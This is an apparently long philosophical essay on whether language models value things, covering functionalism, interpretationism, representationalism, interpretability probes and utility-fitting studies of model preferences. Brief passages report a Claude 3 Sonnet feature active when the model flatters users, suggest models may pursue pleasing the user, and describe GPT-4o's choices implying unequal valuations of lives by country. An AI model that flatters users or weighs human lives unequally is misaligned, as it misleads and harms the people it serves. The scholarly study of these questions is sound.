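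The description "the state that fills the honesty role in this model" leaves open what that state is. Lewis's definition of pain likewise doesn't specify whether the state that fills the pain role is neural activity, currents on a silicon chip or something in an enormous assemblage of beer cans. He thought the scientific evidence already favored neural activity in humans, but that scientists had yet to discover which pattern of activity it is.

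The phrase can also refer to different states in different models, much as "the capital" refers to Paris in France and to Tokyo in Japan. In one model it might refer to a direction in the activations of a single layer, and in another to something spread across many layers.

The philosopher Saul Kripke denied that mental terms can shift like this. He held that "pain" is a rigid designator, a term that names the same thing in every possible situation. Lewis objected by asking readers to imagine a situation exactly like one in which they were in severe pain, except that a different state fills the pain role in them. They could not tell the two situations apart without a laborious investigation. But if "pain" rigidly named the state that actually fills the role, they would be in pain in only one of the situations and would notice the difference at once.

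The argument assumes that "pain" names the state that actually fills the pain role. Role functionalists reject this. They think "pain" names the second-order property of having some state that fills the role. On their view "pain" can be rigid, because it names that same property in every possible situation.

Whether "the state that fills the role" refers to anything depends on how many states fill it. Functionalists usually require that in each individual exactly one set of states satisfies their definitions. Lewis once thought that a mental term would name nothing if two states filled its role. He later preferred to treat the term as ambiguous, like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons.

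### When different states fill one role

The main argument against the occupant view is multiple realization. Putnam used it against the theory that every type of mental state is a type of brain state. On that theory, all creatures that can be hungry must share some physical state whenever they are hungry, and he thought it unlikely that mammals and octopuses do. Against the occupant view of valuing, the argument has three premises:

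1. If "valuing honesty" names the occupant of the honesty role, two models both value honesty only if the same state fills the role in both.
2. Different states can fill the role in two models.
3. Two such models would both value honesty.

It follows that "valuing honesty" does not name the occupant. Role functionalists avoid this difficulty because the two models share the second-order property.

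Lewis's distinction gives occupant theorists a reply. They can restrict each identity to a kind, so that pain in humans is a neural state and pain in Martians is a hydraulic one. They can then reject the first premise by treating "valuing honesty" like "being in pain", as a description true of both models, and using another term for the occupant in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many functionalists find this sort of reply insufficient. They want creatures with the same functional organisation to be in literally the same mental state, and Lewis's account gives them only a shared property of being in some state or other.

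Another reply is that the two models do share an occupant, the disjunctive property of being in state N₁ or state N₂. Zhong's complaint about justice, that a disjunction explains too little, applies here too. Lewis also rejected disjunctive occupants. He compared citing one to saying that some meat cooked because it was "fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora", when someone had fried it in Footscray. The disjunction is true of the meat, but only the frying cooked it. An occupant must have the effects that the role specifies, so a property that causes nothing cannot be one.

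One could also stop identifying types of mental state with types of physical state, and claim only that each particular episode of pain is some physical event. Lewis thought this weaker claim was unnecessary and hard to work out. Part of the role of pain is to prevent undivided attention to anything else, and when pain does this, there is no episode of undivided attention for it to be related to. Valuing honesty raises the same difficulty, because much of its role is to prevent lies, and when it does, there is no lie for it to be related to.

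Multiple realization may also be rarer than it looks. Lewis imagined two calculators of the same design. When they add columns of numbers, a switch determines whether the amount to carry goes into register A or register B. The switch is set differently in the two machines. Lewis recommended saying that in both machines a state of the register that the switch selects fills the role of carrying seventeen, although one could also say that different states fill it. Likewise, under any sensible description, the same things fill the same roles in two networks that differ only in the order in which they list their neurons.

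The occupant of a role also depends on the level of description. Program B stores one score for each task, and w's score of 4 occupies the role of favouring w. But storing a 4 is also a role, and the pattern of voltages that occupies it can differ between computers. An occupant theorist can therefore find more in common between two systems by describing their states more abstractly.

### The exclusion argument

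The best-known argument against the second-order view concerns causes. Norman Malcolm gave an early version, and Jaegwon Kim developed it into what philosophers call the exclusion argument. It can be stated for program B's choice of w over z:

1. w's score of 4, together with z's score of 1 and the rule for comparing scores, was enough to cause the choice.
2. The second-order property of having some state that fills the role of favouring w is not the same property as having a score of 4 for w.
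3. If one property is enough to cause an effect, no other property also causes it, unless the effect has two independent causes, as when two bullets hit a victim at the same moment.
4. The choice did not have two independent causes.
5. So having some state that fills the role did not cause the choice.

If valuing w is the second-order property, then B did not choose w because it values w. The occupant view avoids this conclusion because it identifies the state that favours w with the score, which is a cause. Lewis considered this a decisive advantage. He thought that counting the second-order property as a further cause would be absurd double-counting.

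Most replies reject the third premise. Barry Loewer and others argue that it assumes a cause must produce its effect, as a push produces motion. If an effect only has to depend on its cause, the second-order property qualifies as a cause, since B would not have chosen w if it had no state that made it favour w. But it is hard to say which dependences are causal. For example, a storm might not have come if the barometer had not fallen, but the barometer did not cause the storm.

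Stephen Yablo compares a mental property and its realizer to being red and being scarlet. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet tile. The tile's being red and its being scarlet don't compete as causes. Its being red is the better explanation because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson tile. Similarly, in program B, w would still have won all its pairs with a score of 3.5 or 5, so its exact score of 4 is more specific than the choice required. Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson suggest instead that a mental property and its realizer don't compete because the causal powers of the mental property are some of the realizer's causal powers.

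The argument may also rule out too many causes. The voltages in the computer were enough to cause B's choice, and storing a 4 is not the same property as having those voltages, since other voltages could store a 4. By the third premise, the score did not cause the choice either. By the same reasoning, the activations that researchers alter when they steer a language model would cause nothing, and neither would most properties studied in biology or economics. That is a good reason to doubt the third premise, although it does not show which rival account of causation is correct.

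### Is it empty to explain a choice by a disposition?

Even if second-order properties can be causes, explanations that mention them may be empty. In a play by Molière, a student doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. The explanation "the program chose w because it has a state that makes it choose w" seems just as empty. If valuing w means having such a state, then by definition a program that values w tends to choose it. And if causes and effects are only contingently connected, as David Hume held, a property whose definition includes an effect cannot cause that effect.

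Occupant theorists can easily answer that the connection between a state and its effects is contingent. A score of 4 for w could have existed in a program that does not use scores to choose. Similarly, on Lewis's view, the state that is pain could have lacked its usual effects. It would then not have deserved the name "pain", because the name is necessarily connected with those effects.

Role functionalists can reply that a mental state has effects that its definition does not mention. Even if pain causes wincing by definition, psychologists might discover that it also makes people resilient. Suppose a definition of "values honesty" mentions only a state that counts against replies the model believes to be false. If researchers found that models with this state also admit their mistakes more often, that would be an informative generalisation about valuing honesty. The reply works best when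 the definition mentions few effects, because that leaves more for experiments to discover.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed that a property can explain an effect without producing it, by ensuring that something else does. They called this program explanation. In one of their examples, a closed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. Particular molecules break the glass by hitting it, but the boiling ensures that some molecules or other will have enough momentum to break it. Jackson and Pettit compared the boiling to a computer program, which ensures a result that the computer's electronic parts produce.

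In the same way, having some state that fills the role of favouring w ensures that a suitable cause of the choice is present. In B, that cause is w's score. Jackson and Pettit can therefore accept the exclusion argument's conclusion that the second-order property does not produce the choice, and still use that property to explain the choice.

A program explanation contains information that a description of the actual cause may lack. Someone who knows only that w had a score of 4 and z a score of 1 knows what caused this choice, but not that many other stored items would have had the same effect. Zhong describes two influential accounts of explanation. On one, explaining something means giving information about its causal history, and on the other it means giving a unified account of many phenomena. Program explanation does reasonably well on both, because it implies that the causal history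 of the choice included a state of a certain sort, and it covers programs that store their preferences in different ways.

This answers the charge of emptiness better for some roles than for others. Saying that a model chose task w because it has some state that makes it choose w rules out a random choice and a rule of taking the first task offered, but little else. The honesty role has much more content. If a model refused to flatter a user because some state in it counts against any reply the model believes is false, whatever the topic, then the same state should also affect its answers about medicine and tax law, which an observer can check.

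### What programs B and C share

Program C makes the same choices as B but has separate lists of scores for questions and commands. On the occupant view, "the state that makes it favour w" refers to a single score in B. In C, the phrase is either ambiguous between two scores, like "the moon of Mars", or refers to the pair. So B and C have the same preferences, but different occupants fill the role.

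Lewis's calculators suggest an objection. In both B and C, w has a score of 4 in the list that the request selects, though in B every request selects the same list. This description is accurate, but it omits that one edit can change C's choices in one format only. An even more abstract description, "the stored items that the request selects favour w", is also true of program A, which has only a table of verdicts. At that level of abstraction, the supposed common occupant hardly differs from the second-order property.

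On the second-order view, whether B and C share the property of having something that fills the role depends on how strictly the role is defined. Under the loose definition of favouring w, both have it, but a programmer cannot infer from this that an edit that works in B will work in C. Under the stricter definition, which requires a single state behind every choice involving w, only B has it.

### Which roles require an occupant?

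Although the two views disagree about what a mental term names, both entail that an occupant exists whenever a role-based attribution is true, provided that the role is causal. Let R(s, m) mean that state s has the causes and effects in system m that the role of favouring w specifies. The definition is then:

m favours w if and only if (∃s)[m has s & R(s, m)]

Anyone who says that a system m favours w has to accept that m has a state s that plays the role of favouring w. Occupant theorists use "the state that favours w" as a name for s, while role functionalists use "favouring w" as a name for the property of having some such state. On both views, the attribution is false if m has no such state.

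A role that consists only of inputs and outputs has no such consequence. One could define favouring w like this:

m favours w if and only if, for every other task t, m would choose w when someone offered it w and t

This definition doesn't mention any state of m. Logical behaviourists defined mental terms this way, and functionalists added links to other internal states.

A real system's choices always have causes inside it, but this follows from how computers and brains work, so it does not show that the input-output definition itself implies an occupant of the role. The causes also need not include a single state behind all the choices, as program A's separate verdicts show. If favouring w is defined by a causal role that only a single state can fill, then A does not favour w, however reliably it chooses w.

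## Can a system value something with no internal state for it?

If "favouring w" means only that a program would choose w over each alternative, a program can favour w without having any single state that makes it do so. Some philosophers think people can likewise want or value something without any single state that makes them do so. Others hold that anything that has a desire or a value must contain a representation with the right meaning.

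### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett described three stances for predicting what a system will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could take the physical stance and calculate how current will flow through its circuits. Someone who knew the program could take the design stance and predict that each part will do what its designer built it to do. Most players instead take the intentional stance, in which they assume that the computer wants to win, work out its best move and expect that move.

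Dennett held that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025) if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well, and that it then has desires in the same sense. He did not think everything met this standard. We could say that a lectern stays put because it wants to be at the centre of the universe and believes it is already there, but this predicts nothing that we did not already expect.

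Dennett thought that very predictable agents probably contain something like representations. In his view, these would help explain how a system behaves like a believer, but they are not what makes it a believer.

Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. On this view, "this model values honesty" is true if valuing honesty is part of a good explanation of what the model does. The attribution does not imply that the model has any particular kind of internal state, so it picks out neither a first-order property that fills a role nor the second-order property of having some property that fills it.

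*AI Wellbeing* discusses language agents built by Park and colleagues, which are software characters controlled by a language model. Park and colleagues gave one agent a description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. *AI Wellbeing* argues that without this goal, little would unify the agent's many conversations during the day or explain why the party gradually took shape. The source of the goal is easy to find in this case because it is written in the description. But interpretationists would say that an agent that behaved the same way wanted the party even if nobody could find such a text.

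The forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the physical and design stances are not enough for predicting language models, because thinking about graphics cards and network layers hardly helps anyone prompt a model. This describes users well but applies less to researchers, who can predict some of a model's choices from changes they make to its activations.

### Real patterns

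Talk of beliefs and desires could be useful without being true. Dennett addressed this worry in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he proposed that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item.

The 6,000 tasks that Gilg and colleagues used make 17,997,000 possible pairs. Suppose a program's choices in all these pairs fit a single ranking. Listing the choices takes one bit per pair, or nearly 18 million bits, while specifying the ranking takes only about 67,000. Even if 1 per cent of the choices did not fit the ranking, the ranking and an efficiently coded list of exceptions would together take about 1.5 million bits. The ranking is therefore a real pattern in Dennett's sense, even if the program stores each of its 18 million choices separately.

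A model's behavior can contain more than one real pattern. Suppose one observer says that a model values honesty, and dismisses its occasional white lies as noise. Another says that it values users' trust, and dismisses some of its blunter answers as noise. Both descriptions are short and predict well, although they disagree about a few future cases. On Dennett's view, there is a fact about whether each description captures a pattern, but there may be no deeper fact that makes one correct and the other wrong.

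Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply their version of interpretationism, which they call objective interpretationism, to ChatGPT. They compare desires to tectonic plates. The existence of plates depends entirely on whether our best geological theory includes them, which it should do only if they help explain what geologists observe. In psychology the data is behaviour, so ChatGPT has a desire if and only if that desire is part of the best theory of how it behaves. Goldstein and Lederman think such desires are as real as plates and do not require structured internal representations. They also treat each conversation as a separate agent, so two conversations with the same model can involve different desires.

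On this view, there is still a fact about what a system values wherever one theory of its behaviour is best. The comparison with plates also suggests an objection. Geologists believe in plates because mountains and earthquakes must have a cause, and they take plates to be that cause. If a desire explains behaviour in the same way, one would expect to find something inside the system that produces the behaviour. Goldstein and Lederman can answer that a theory may explain many cases by unifying them, as a ranking does for millions of choices, without describing what produces each one.

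### Matching a stereotype

Eric Schwitzgebel also denies that belief requires an internal representation, but his account depends on a person's dispositions, not on how well someone could interpret that person. A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something in certain conditions, as sugar tends to dissolve in water. According to Schwitzgebel, to believe something is just to have, to an appropriate degree, the dispositions typical of people who believe it, including dispositions to feel and think as well as to act.

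Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, illustrate the account with a teacher who readily says that girls and boys can be equally good at maths. But she overestimates the boys in her class, underestimates the girls, and has to force herself to show appreciation for the girls' skills. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no clear answer to whether she believes what she says, because she has some of the dispositions typical of that belief and lacks others. The facts about her dispositions are all definite, but they don't settle whether she believes it.

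The representationalists Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who think that a belief is an internally stored representation, suggest instead that the teacher has two conflicting beliefs. She uses one when she deliberates and speaks, and the other guides how she treats her pupils. This explains the conflict, while Schwitzgebel's account only describes it. But the explanation works only if she has two systems with access to different representations, and Schwitzgebel disputes that the evidence supports this.

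On the simplest analysis, saying that a model is disposed to tell the truth means that if someone asked it a question, it would probably answer truthfully. This analysis refers to no internal state, so the attribution picks out neither a first-order property inside the model nor a second-order one. Some philosophers instead define a disposition as the property of having some property that would cause the behaviour. That is a second-order property, like being poisonous, but the internal state that causes one truthful answer could differ from the state that causes another.

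The dispositions to feel raise a further problem, since it is controversial whether AI systems feel anything. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Schwitzgebel has proposed a modified notion, "belief*", that avoids questions about consciousness. One could define "valuing*" in the same way, leaving out the emotions people typically have about what they value.

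### Representations with content

Jerry Fodor held that a person who wants something has an internal representation of it and uses that representation in the way that is characteristic of wanting. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he stated this for mental states such as belief and desire in general. For the desire that p, where p is any outcome, the claim is:

m desires that p if and only if (∃r)[m contains r, r means that p & m uses r as a desire]

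The same representation could be a belief or a value, depending on how the system uses it. A chess player who believes she will win and one who wants to win both represent themselves winning, but only the wish to win makes a player look for winning moves.

For Fodor, a system has a desire if and only if it contains a representation with the right meaning and use, so there is usually a yes-or-no fact about whether it has that desire. This formula has the same form as the role functionalist's definition. Having some representation that satisfies the formula is a second-order property, while the particular representation that satisfies it is a first-order state.

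Dennett objected by citing a chess programmer, who said of a rival program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, since opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program represented the rule that it should get its queen out early. The tendency resulted from many other things that the program did represent.

Fodor replied that a system has to represent the thoughts that cause its behaviour, but not the rules by which it moves from one thought to the next, which can be built in. Program B, for example, stores a score for every task, but it may store no instruction that means "prefer higher scores", because its circuits can carry out the comparison. Similarly, a language model might be honest because of how it processes text in general rather than because it represents honesty as a goal. On a strict version of Fodor's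 view, such a model would behave honestly without valuing honesty.

### Barak's relationship

Jahn and Beck argue that philosophers have overlooked the same division in theories of valuing. On what they call the surface account, valuing something means having enough of the dispositions characteristic of valuing it, to a sufficient degree. On the layer account, it means having a mental state that represents the thing as valuable. That state usually causes the dispositions, so they are evidence of valuing but do not constitute it.

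Their central case is about Barak and his partner, Abby. At first he works hard to resolve tensions, shares in her joys and troubles, and takes her needs seriously when he makes decisions. Then his job, his health and the loss of friends begin to wear him down. He forgets her needs and sometimes lacks the strength to deal with conflicts. When they talk about it, he tells her that he still values their relationship. Later he becomes severely depressed and loses almost all of the dispositions he once had, but he would still sincerely say that he values the relationship.

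| Stage | Surface account | Layer account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the difficulties | He values it, because he has the dispositions | He values it, and his dispositions are evidence of this |
| When he and Abby talk | Unclear, since he has lost some of the dispositions | He probably values it, given what he says and does |
| During the depression | He does not value it | He may still value it, and his sincere statement is evidence |

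One might reply that the depression only masks Barak's dispositions, as a wrapper around a glass keeps it from breaking without making it less fragile. If a drug cured him, the dispositions might all return. Jahn and Beck answer that Barak has lost the disposition to give weight to Abby's needs, even if he keeps the disposition to do so when not depressed. They accept that people who hold the surface account may disagree about which of these two dispositions valuing requires.

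The same choice arises with language models. A model may tell the truth in ordinary use but lie when a prompt asks it to play a swindler. On the surface account, whether it values honesty depends on whether the relevant disposition is to tell the truth whatever the prompt, or only without such prompts. On the layer account, it depends on whether the model still represents honesty as valuable while it lies. If the model said that it does, this would be weaker evidence than Barak's assurance, because researchers have found gaps between what models say about themselves and what they do.

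Jahn and Beck argue that philosophers who ignore the distinction between the two accounts talk past each other, but they do not choose between the accounts themselves. Samuel Scheffler, for example, objects that theories identifying valuing with a belief or desire leave out emotional vulnerability. A defender of the layer account can reply that this vulnerability is a normal effect of valuing and so does not belong in its definition. Scheffler's own account is ambiguous because he says that valuing "involves" a belief that the thing is good along with several dispositions, without specifying whether all of these make up valuing or some only accompany it.

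They think the choice depends largely on what we want to use the concept for. The layer account may give us deeper explanations, because it locates valuing in an agent's mental architecture. The surface account lets us predict more directly how people will behave, and it encourages them to examine their conduct before they claim to value something. But these purposes depend on our values. For example, someone could adopt the surface account because she values honest self-examination, then apply it to herself and find that she only says she values it.

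On the surface account, attributing a value to a system picks out no internal property if we understand dispositions in the simple way Jahn and Beck do. The layer account always requires an internal state but allows different views of what that state is. If representations are physical structures, valuing is being in a certain first-order state. Jahn and Beck note that role functionalists instead identify representations with second-order properties.

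### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block argued against purely behavioural accounts of the mind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was thinking of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or machine and tries to tell which it is. On a behavioural account, conversational intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever the judge types.

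Block imagined programmers who list every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. The judge types a message, A. The machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with A and types the next message in it, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and so on. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

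A similar machine poses a problem for behavioural accounts of valuing. If the programmers listed only conversations in which the machine tells the truth, it would answer truthfully on every topic, even when a lie would please the judge. Yet nothing in it would represent an answer as true or weigh against a lie.

One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 sensible messages to choose from at each turn. After 27 turns there are 1,000²⁷ = 10⁸¹ possible conversations, more than the usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. So any real system that does well in long conversations must produce its replies in some other way. Block answered that a theory of what intelligence is must also give the right result for machines that are merely possible. A defender can still claim that good conversation is excellent evidence of intelligence in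 practice. This is plausible, but a defender who says it agrees with Block that behaviour is a sign of something else.

Another reply adds a condition on how the system produces its behaviour, such as that it not need exponentially more storage as conversations get longer. This excludes Block's machine, but the account is then no longer purely behavioural, because nobody can tell from a system's replies alone whether it meets the condition. Still, the condition rules out one sort of mechanism without requiring any particular state, so an attribution that depends on it does not refer to an occupant of the functional role.

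Interpretationists can also answer that the value belongs to the programmers, if they require beliefs and desires to explain behaviour and not just predict it. The best explanation of the machine's truthful replies is that the programmers selected them. But if the same list had come about by an enormous coincidence, there would be no programmers to credit with the value.

Program A is a Block machine for six questions, and the objection that nobody could build a Block machine does not apply to programs like it. Even a table of verdicts for all pairs of 6,000 tasks would take up about 2.2 megabytes, less than many photographs. A favours w if favouring w requires only making the right choices. If the choices must also not come from a table of ready-made answers, then A does not favour w, but B and C can.

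To add a fifth task, v, to Program A, a programmer has to add four verdicts to its table, one for v against each of the old tasks. Only five of the 16 possible sets of verdicts fit a ranking that keeps the old order. Program B needs only one new score, and any score different from the existing four gives v a place in the ranking. So the order in A's choices depends on how the programmer fills in the table, while B's method of choosing guarantees an order. Dennett could still point out that the original six choices show the same pattern in both programs. Block's argument counts against him only if we think that favouring something involves more than the pattern.

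Real language models are far too small to contain Block's list, but they could still have memorised many answers. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite evidence that networks can do more than memorise. One network learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Early in training it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the data it did well on both, because it had learned a general method. Further training then removed the parts that had stored answers.

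Another network learned to play the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers left out of its training all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the network played those games as well as the others. These results make memorisation a poor explanation of what the two networks do, but they do not show that a language model's statements about its own values come from anything more than text it has seen.

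### Representations without settled goals

Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They consider several conditions that philosophers place on representation. An internal state may need to carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour, take part in sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all these conditions.

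Part of the evidence comes from the Othello network. Researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The network was given lists of moves but never a board or the rules, so it seems to have learned to infer the positions from the moves.

Beliefs and desires require representation, but they also have to guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein think producing text can count as action. In one experiment, models played the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers to split some money and a responder can accept the offer or leave both players with nothing. After playing as the responder, the model the study calls ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous offers as the proposer. Coding agents provide stronger evidence because they divide a task into steps, test their work and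 change their plans when something fails.

Goldstein and Levinstein see several reasons for doubt. Users specify the agents' goals, agents often start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and training may leave a patchwork of competing tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. They think instability may be the most serious problem, because a small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently.

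They suggest two answers. Each session may produce a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. In that case, one agent's honesty is little evidence that the next will be honest. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the different behaviour, in which case even truthful answers may not come from valuing honesty.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have dispositions to act, so their evidence of internal representations does not establish that any of these are desires or values. If interpretationism is true, attributing a desire to a model would not pick out an internal property, even if researchers showed that the model had the right dispositions. If representationalism is true, the attribution would pick out the second-order property of having some representation that functions as a desire, and experiments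 could identify the first-order state that plays this role. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle on the representationalist view, because researchers have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people but can examine everything inside a model.

### Can researchers find a mental state inside a model?

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that access to a model's internal workings is much less helpful than it appears. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and infer that it understands, has beliefs and pursues goals. They say this argument does not presuppose functionalism. They title one section with the claim that mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, cannot help us discover models' mental states. There they argue that finding a representation by its methods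 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state.

To argue that a system can follow rules without a corresponding internal state, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module that applies the rules of grammar. She normally builds sentences using shortcuts, such as altering sentences she remembers, and the module occasionally checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever think that she follows the rules even when the module is idle, although a scientist who examined her brain as she spoke would find only the shortcuts. The checking could even happen outside her head, if other people corrected her mistakes. Similarly, a model might reason by certain rules even if nothing in its activations corresponds to them.

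If the same is true of values, a model could value honesty because its developers had repeatedly corrected its lies, even if unrelated shortcuts now produced its truthful answers. Someone who accepts the layer account will say that such a model has learned to act as if it valued honesty. The example is persuasive for rules of grammar, which a community maintains, but it is less clear that developers' corrections can make a value the model's own.

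Cappelen and Dever argue that finding a representation is not sufficient. Their example is a unit in an image classifier that responds most strongly to pictures that look to us like a dog's snout. Researchers may conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by detecting snouts, but the researchers supplied the label "snout". The picture is only an arrangement of pixels, and something further has to make it about snouts for the network.

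Experiments that alter the activations partly answer this. Chalmers describes one in which researchers changed the Othello network's activations from a pattern that a probe classified as a black piece on a certain square to one it classified as a white piece there. The network then made moves that suited a white piece. The researchers' label predicted how the network would use the pattern, which an arbitrary label would not do. Cappelen and Dever could still say that a theory of meaning has to connect such use with content. They allow that findings about mechanisms, combined with philosophical argument, might support conclusions about thought, so their position is milder than the heading.

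Cappelen and Dever hold that "ChatGPT wants to help" can be literally true without referring to anything interpretability researchers could locate. The sentence therefore need not refer to a first-order property inside the network, or to the second-order property of having such a property.

### Interpreting mechanisms and behaviour together

Chalmers accepts that mechanisms need interpretation and proposes a research programme called propositional interpretability. It aims to explain an AI system in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot or wanting it to be hot. Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to identify these attitudes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even when the complete proposition is known, the system could hold it as a goal, a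 belief or a supposition.

Chalmers's model is radical interpretation, the philosophical project of working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Donald Davidson restricted the interpreter to evidence about behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts. For an AI system, Chalmers adds facts about its environment and computational facts, including its structure, weights, activations and history. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's most important goals and judgements as they change.

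He observes that most theories of mental content rely on information, use or both. A state carries information about cats if it occurs when cats are around, and it has the right use if it makes the system respond appropriately to cats. Probes mainly test information, and interventions such as steering test use.

Probing is harder for goals than for beliefs, because training a probe requires independent knowledge of the right answers. Researchers can check which squares on an Othello board are black, but they have no similar record of a model's goals. Gilg and colleagues used the model's choices instead, so their search for an internal preference state began with behavioural evidence.

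Representations may also be too narrow to count as beliefs. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions for a representation to count as a belief: it should generally be true, cohere with other representations, occur across different domains and guide behaviour. The edited representation was false by design, and it also seems not to cohere with the model's other representations. The first condition does not apply to values, since valuing honesty is neither true nor false, but the other three do. The condition about domains would exclude a state that favours honesty only in answers about medicine.

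A thought log might record that a system has the goal of winning at chess. This entry does not identify a first-order state, and it need not imply that the goal has a separate state of its own. Chalmers thinks a neural network can have beliefs and goals without an architecture built around them or a language-like internal code. If a theory of content makes the entry true because some internal state carries the right information and is used in the right way, the entry picks out a second-order property. Chalmers also suggests "mechanism logging", which would record the mechanisms responsible for each attitude and so pick out the first-order properties as well.

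Even when researchers find an internal mechanism, it might be unclear what it is. Researchers have found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters people. Chalmers points out that the feature might correspond to the concept of sycophancy, or even to a goal of being sycophantic, but a system can flatter people without having that concept. If the feature only made the model more likely to flatter, it could still occupy a role defined by its causes and effects, but it would not be the representation that Fodor or the layer account requires.

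## What do choices alone show about a system's goals?

Anyone who can send questions to a language model can record its choices, while searching for internal states requires access to its activations. Some researchers use these choices to calculate how strongly a model favours each outcome, and others use them to measure how far a system behaves as if it were pursuing a goal. Both groups have to assume something about how goals lead to choices.

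### Fitting a utility scale

Economists describe preferences with a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number so that U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. No such function exists if the preferences contain a cycle.

If an agent chooses only between guaranteed outcomes, its choices depend on the order of its scores, not their size. Program B would choose the same tasks if w's score were 100 instead of 4. An observer can distinguish these scores by offering gambles. If w scores 4, x scores 3 and y scores 2, an even chance of w or y has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, the same as a guaranteed x. If w's score is 100, the gamble has an expected utility of 51, and an agent that maximises expected utility will choose it over x.

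Language models sometimes answer the same question differently, so no fixed set of numbers matches all their choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, therefore used a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². If the utilities vary independently and follow normal distributions, the probability of choosing x over y is:

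P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit the recorded choices.

Suppose every variance is 0.5, so the denominator is 1. If a model picks x over y 84 per cent of the time, and y over z equally often, then x's average utility is 1 above y's, and y's is 1 above z's. The formula then predicts that the model will pick x over z 98 per cent of the time. If the model picks x over z only half the time, no averages fit all three pairs with these variances. Researchers therefore leave some choices out of the fitting and check whether the utilities predict them.

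### What Mazeika and colleagues found

Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or some AIs becoming citizens of Japan. They swapped the order of the options and usually gave each model the same prompt ten times. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only a sample, focusing on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and on outcomes they had seldom compared.

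If a model answered at random, its preferences among three outcomes would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) a quarter of the time. In the largest models this happened less than 1 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting better in larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models on religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the left-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent in every case.

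Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities carried over to other kinds of question. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that the utilities describe more than a habit of answering "A" or "B", although the models often named something else.

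To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The fitted utility of N lives in a country is a ln N + b, where a and b are constants for that country. If two countries have the same a, then N₁ lives in one are worth N₂ lives in the other when N₁/N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a). GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a is equal for both countries, b is about 2.3a higher for Japan. Because the difference in b appears in an exponent, a modest change in the fitted utilities can change the exchange rate greatly.

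Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. Their choice data support a claim about a pattern, that one scale summarises many of a model's choices. But a table of verdicts like program A's could fit the same scale. The researchers had to train probes on activations to look for something inside the models that plays the role of a utility.

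### Changing the question

A scale that fits the answers to only one way of asking would be weak evidence of a value. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into several languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated code. The utilities they fitted to GPT-4o's answers correlated strongly across these versions.

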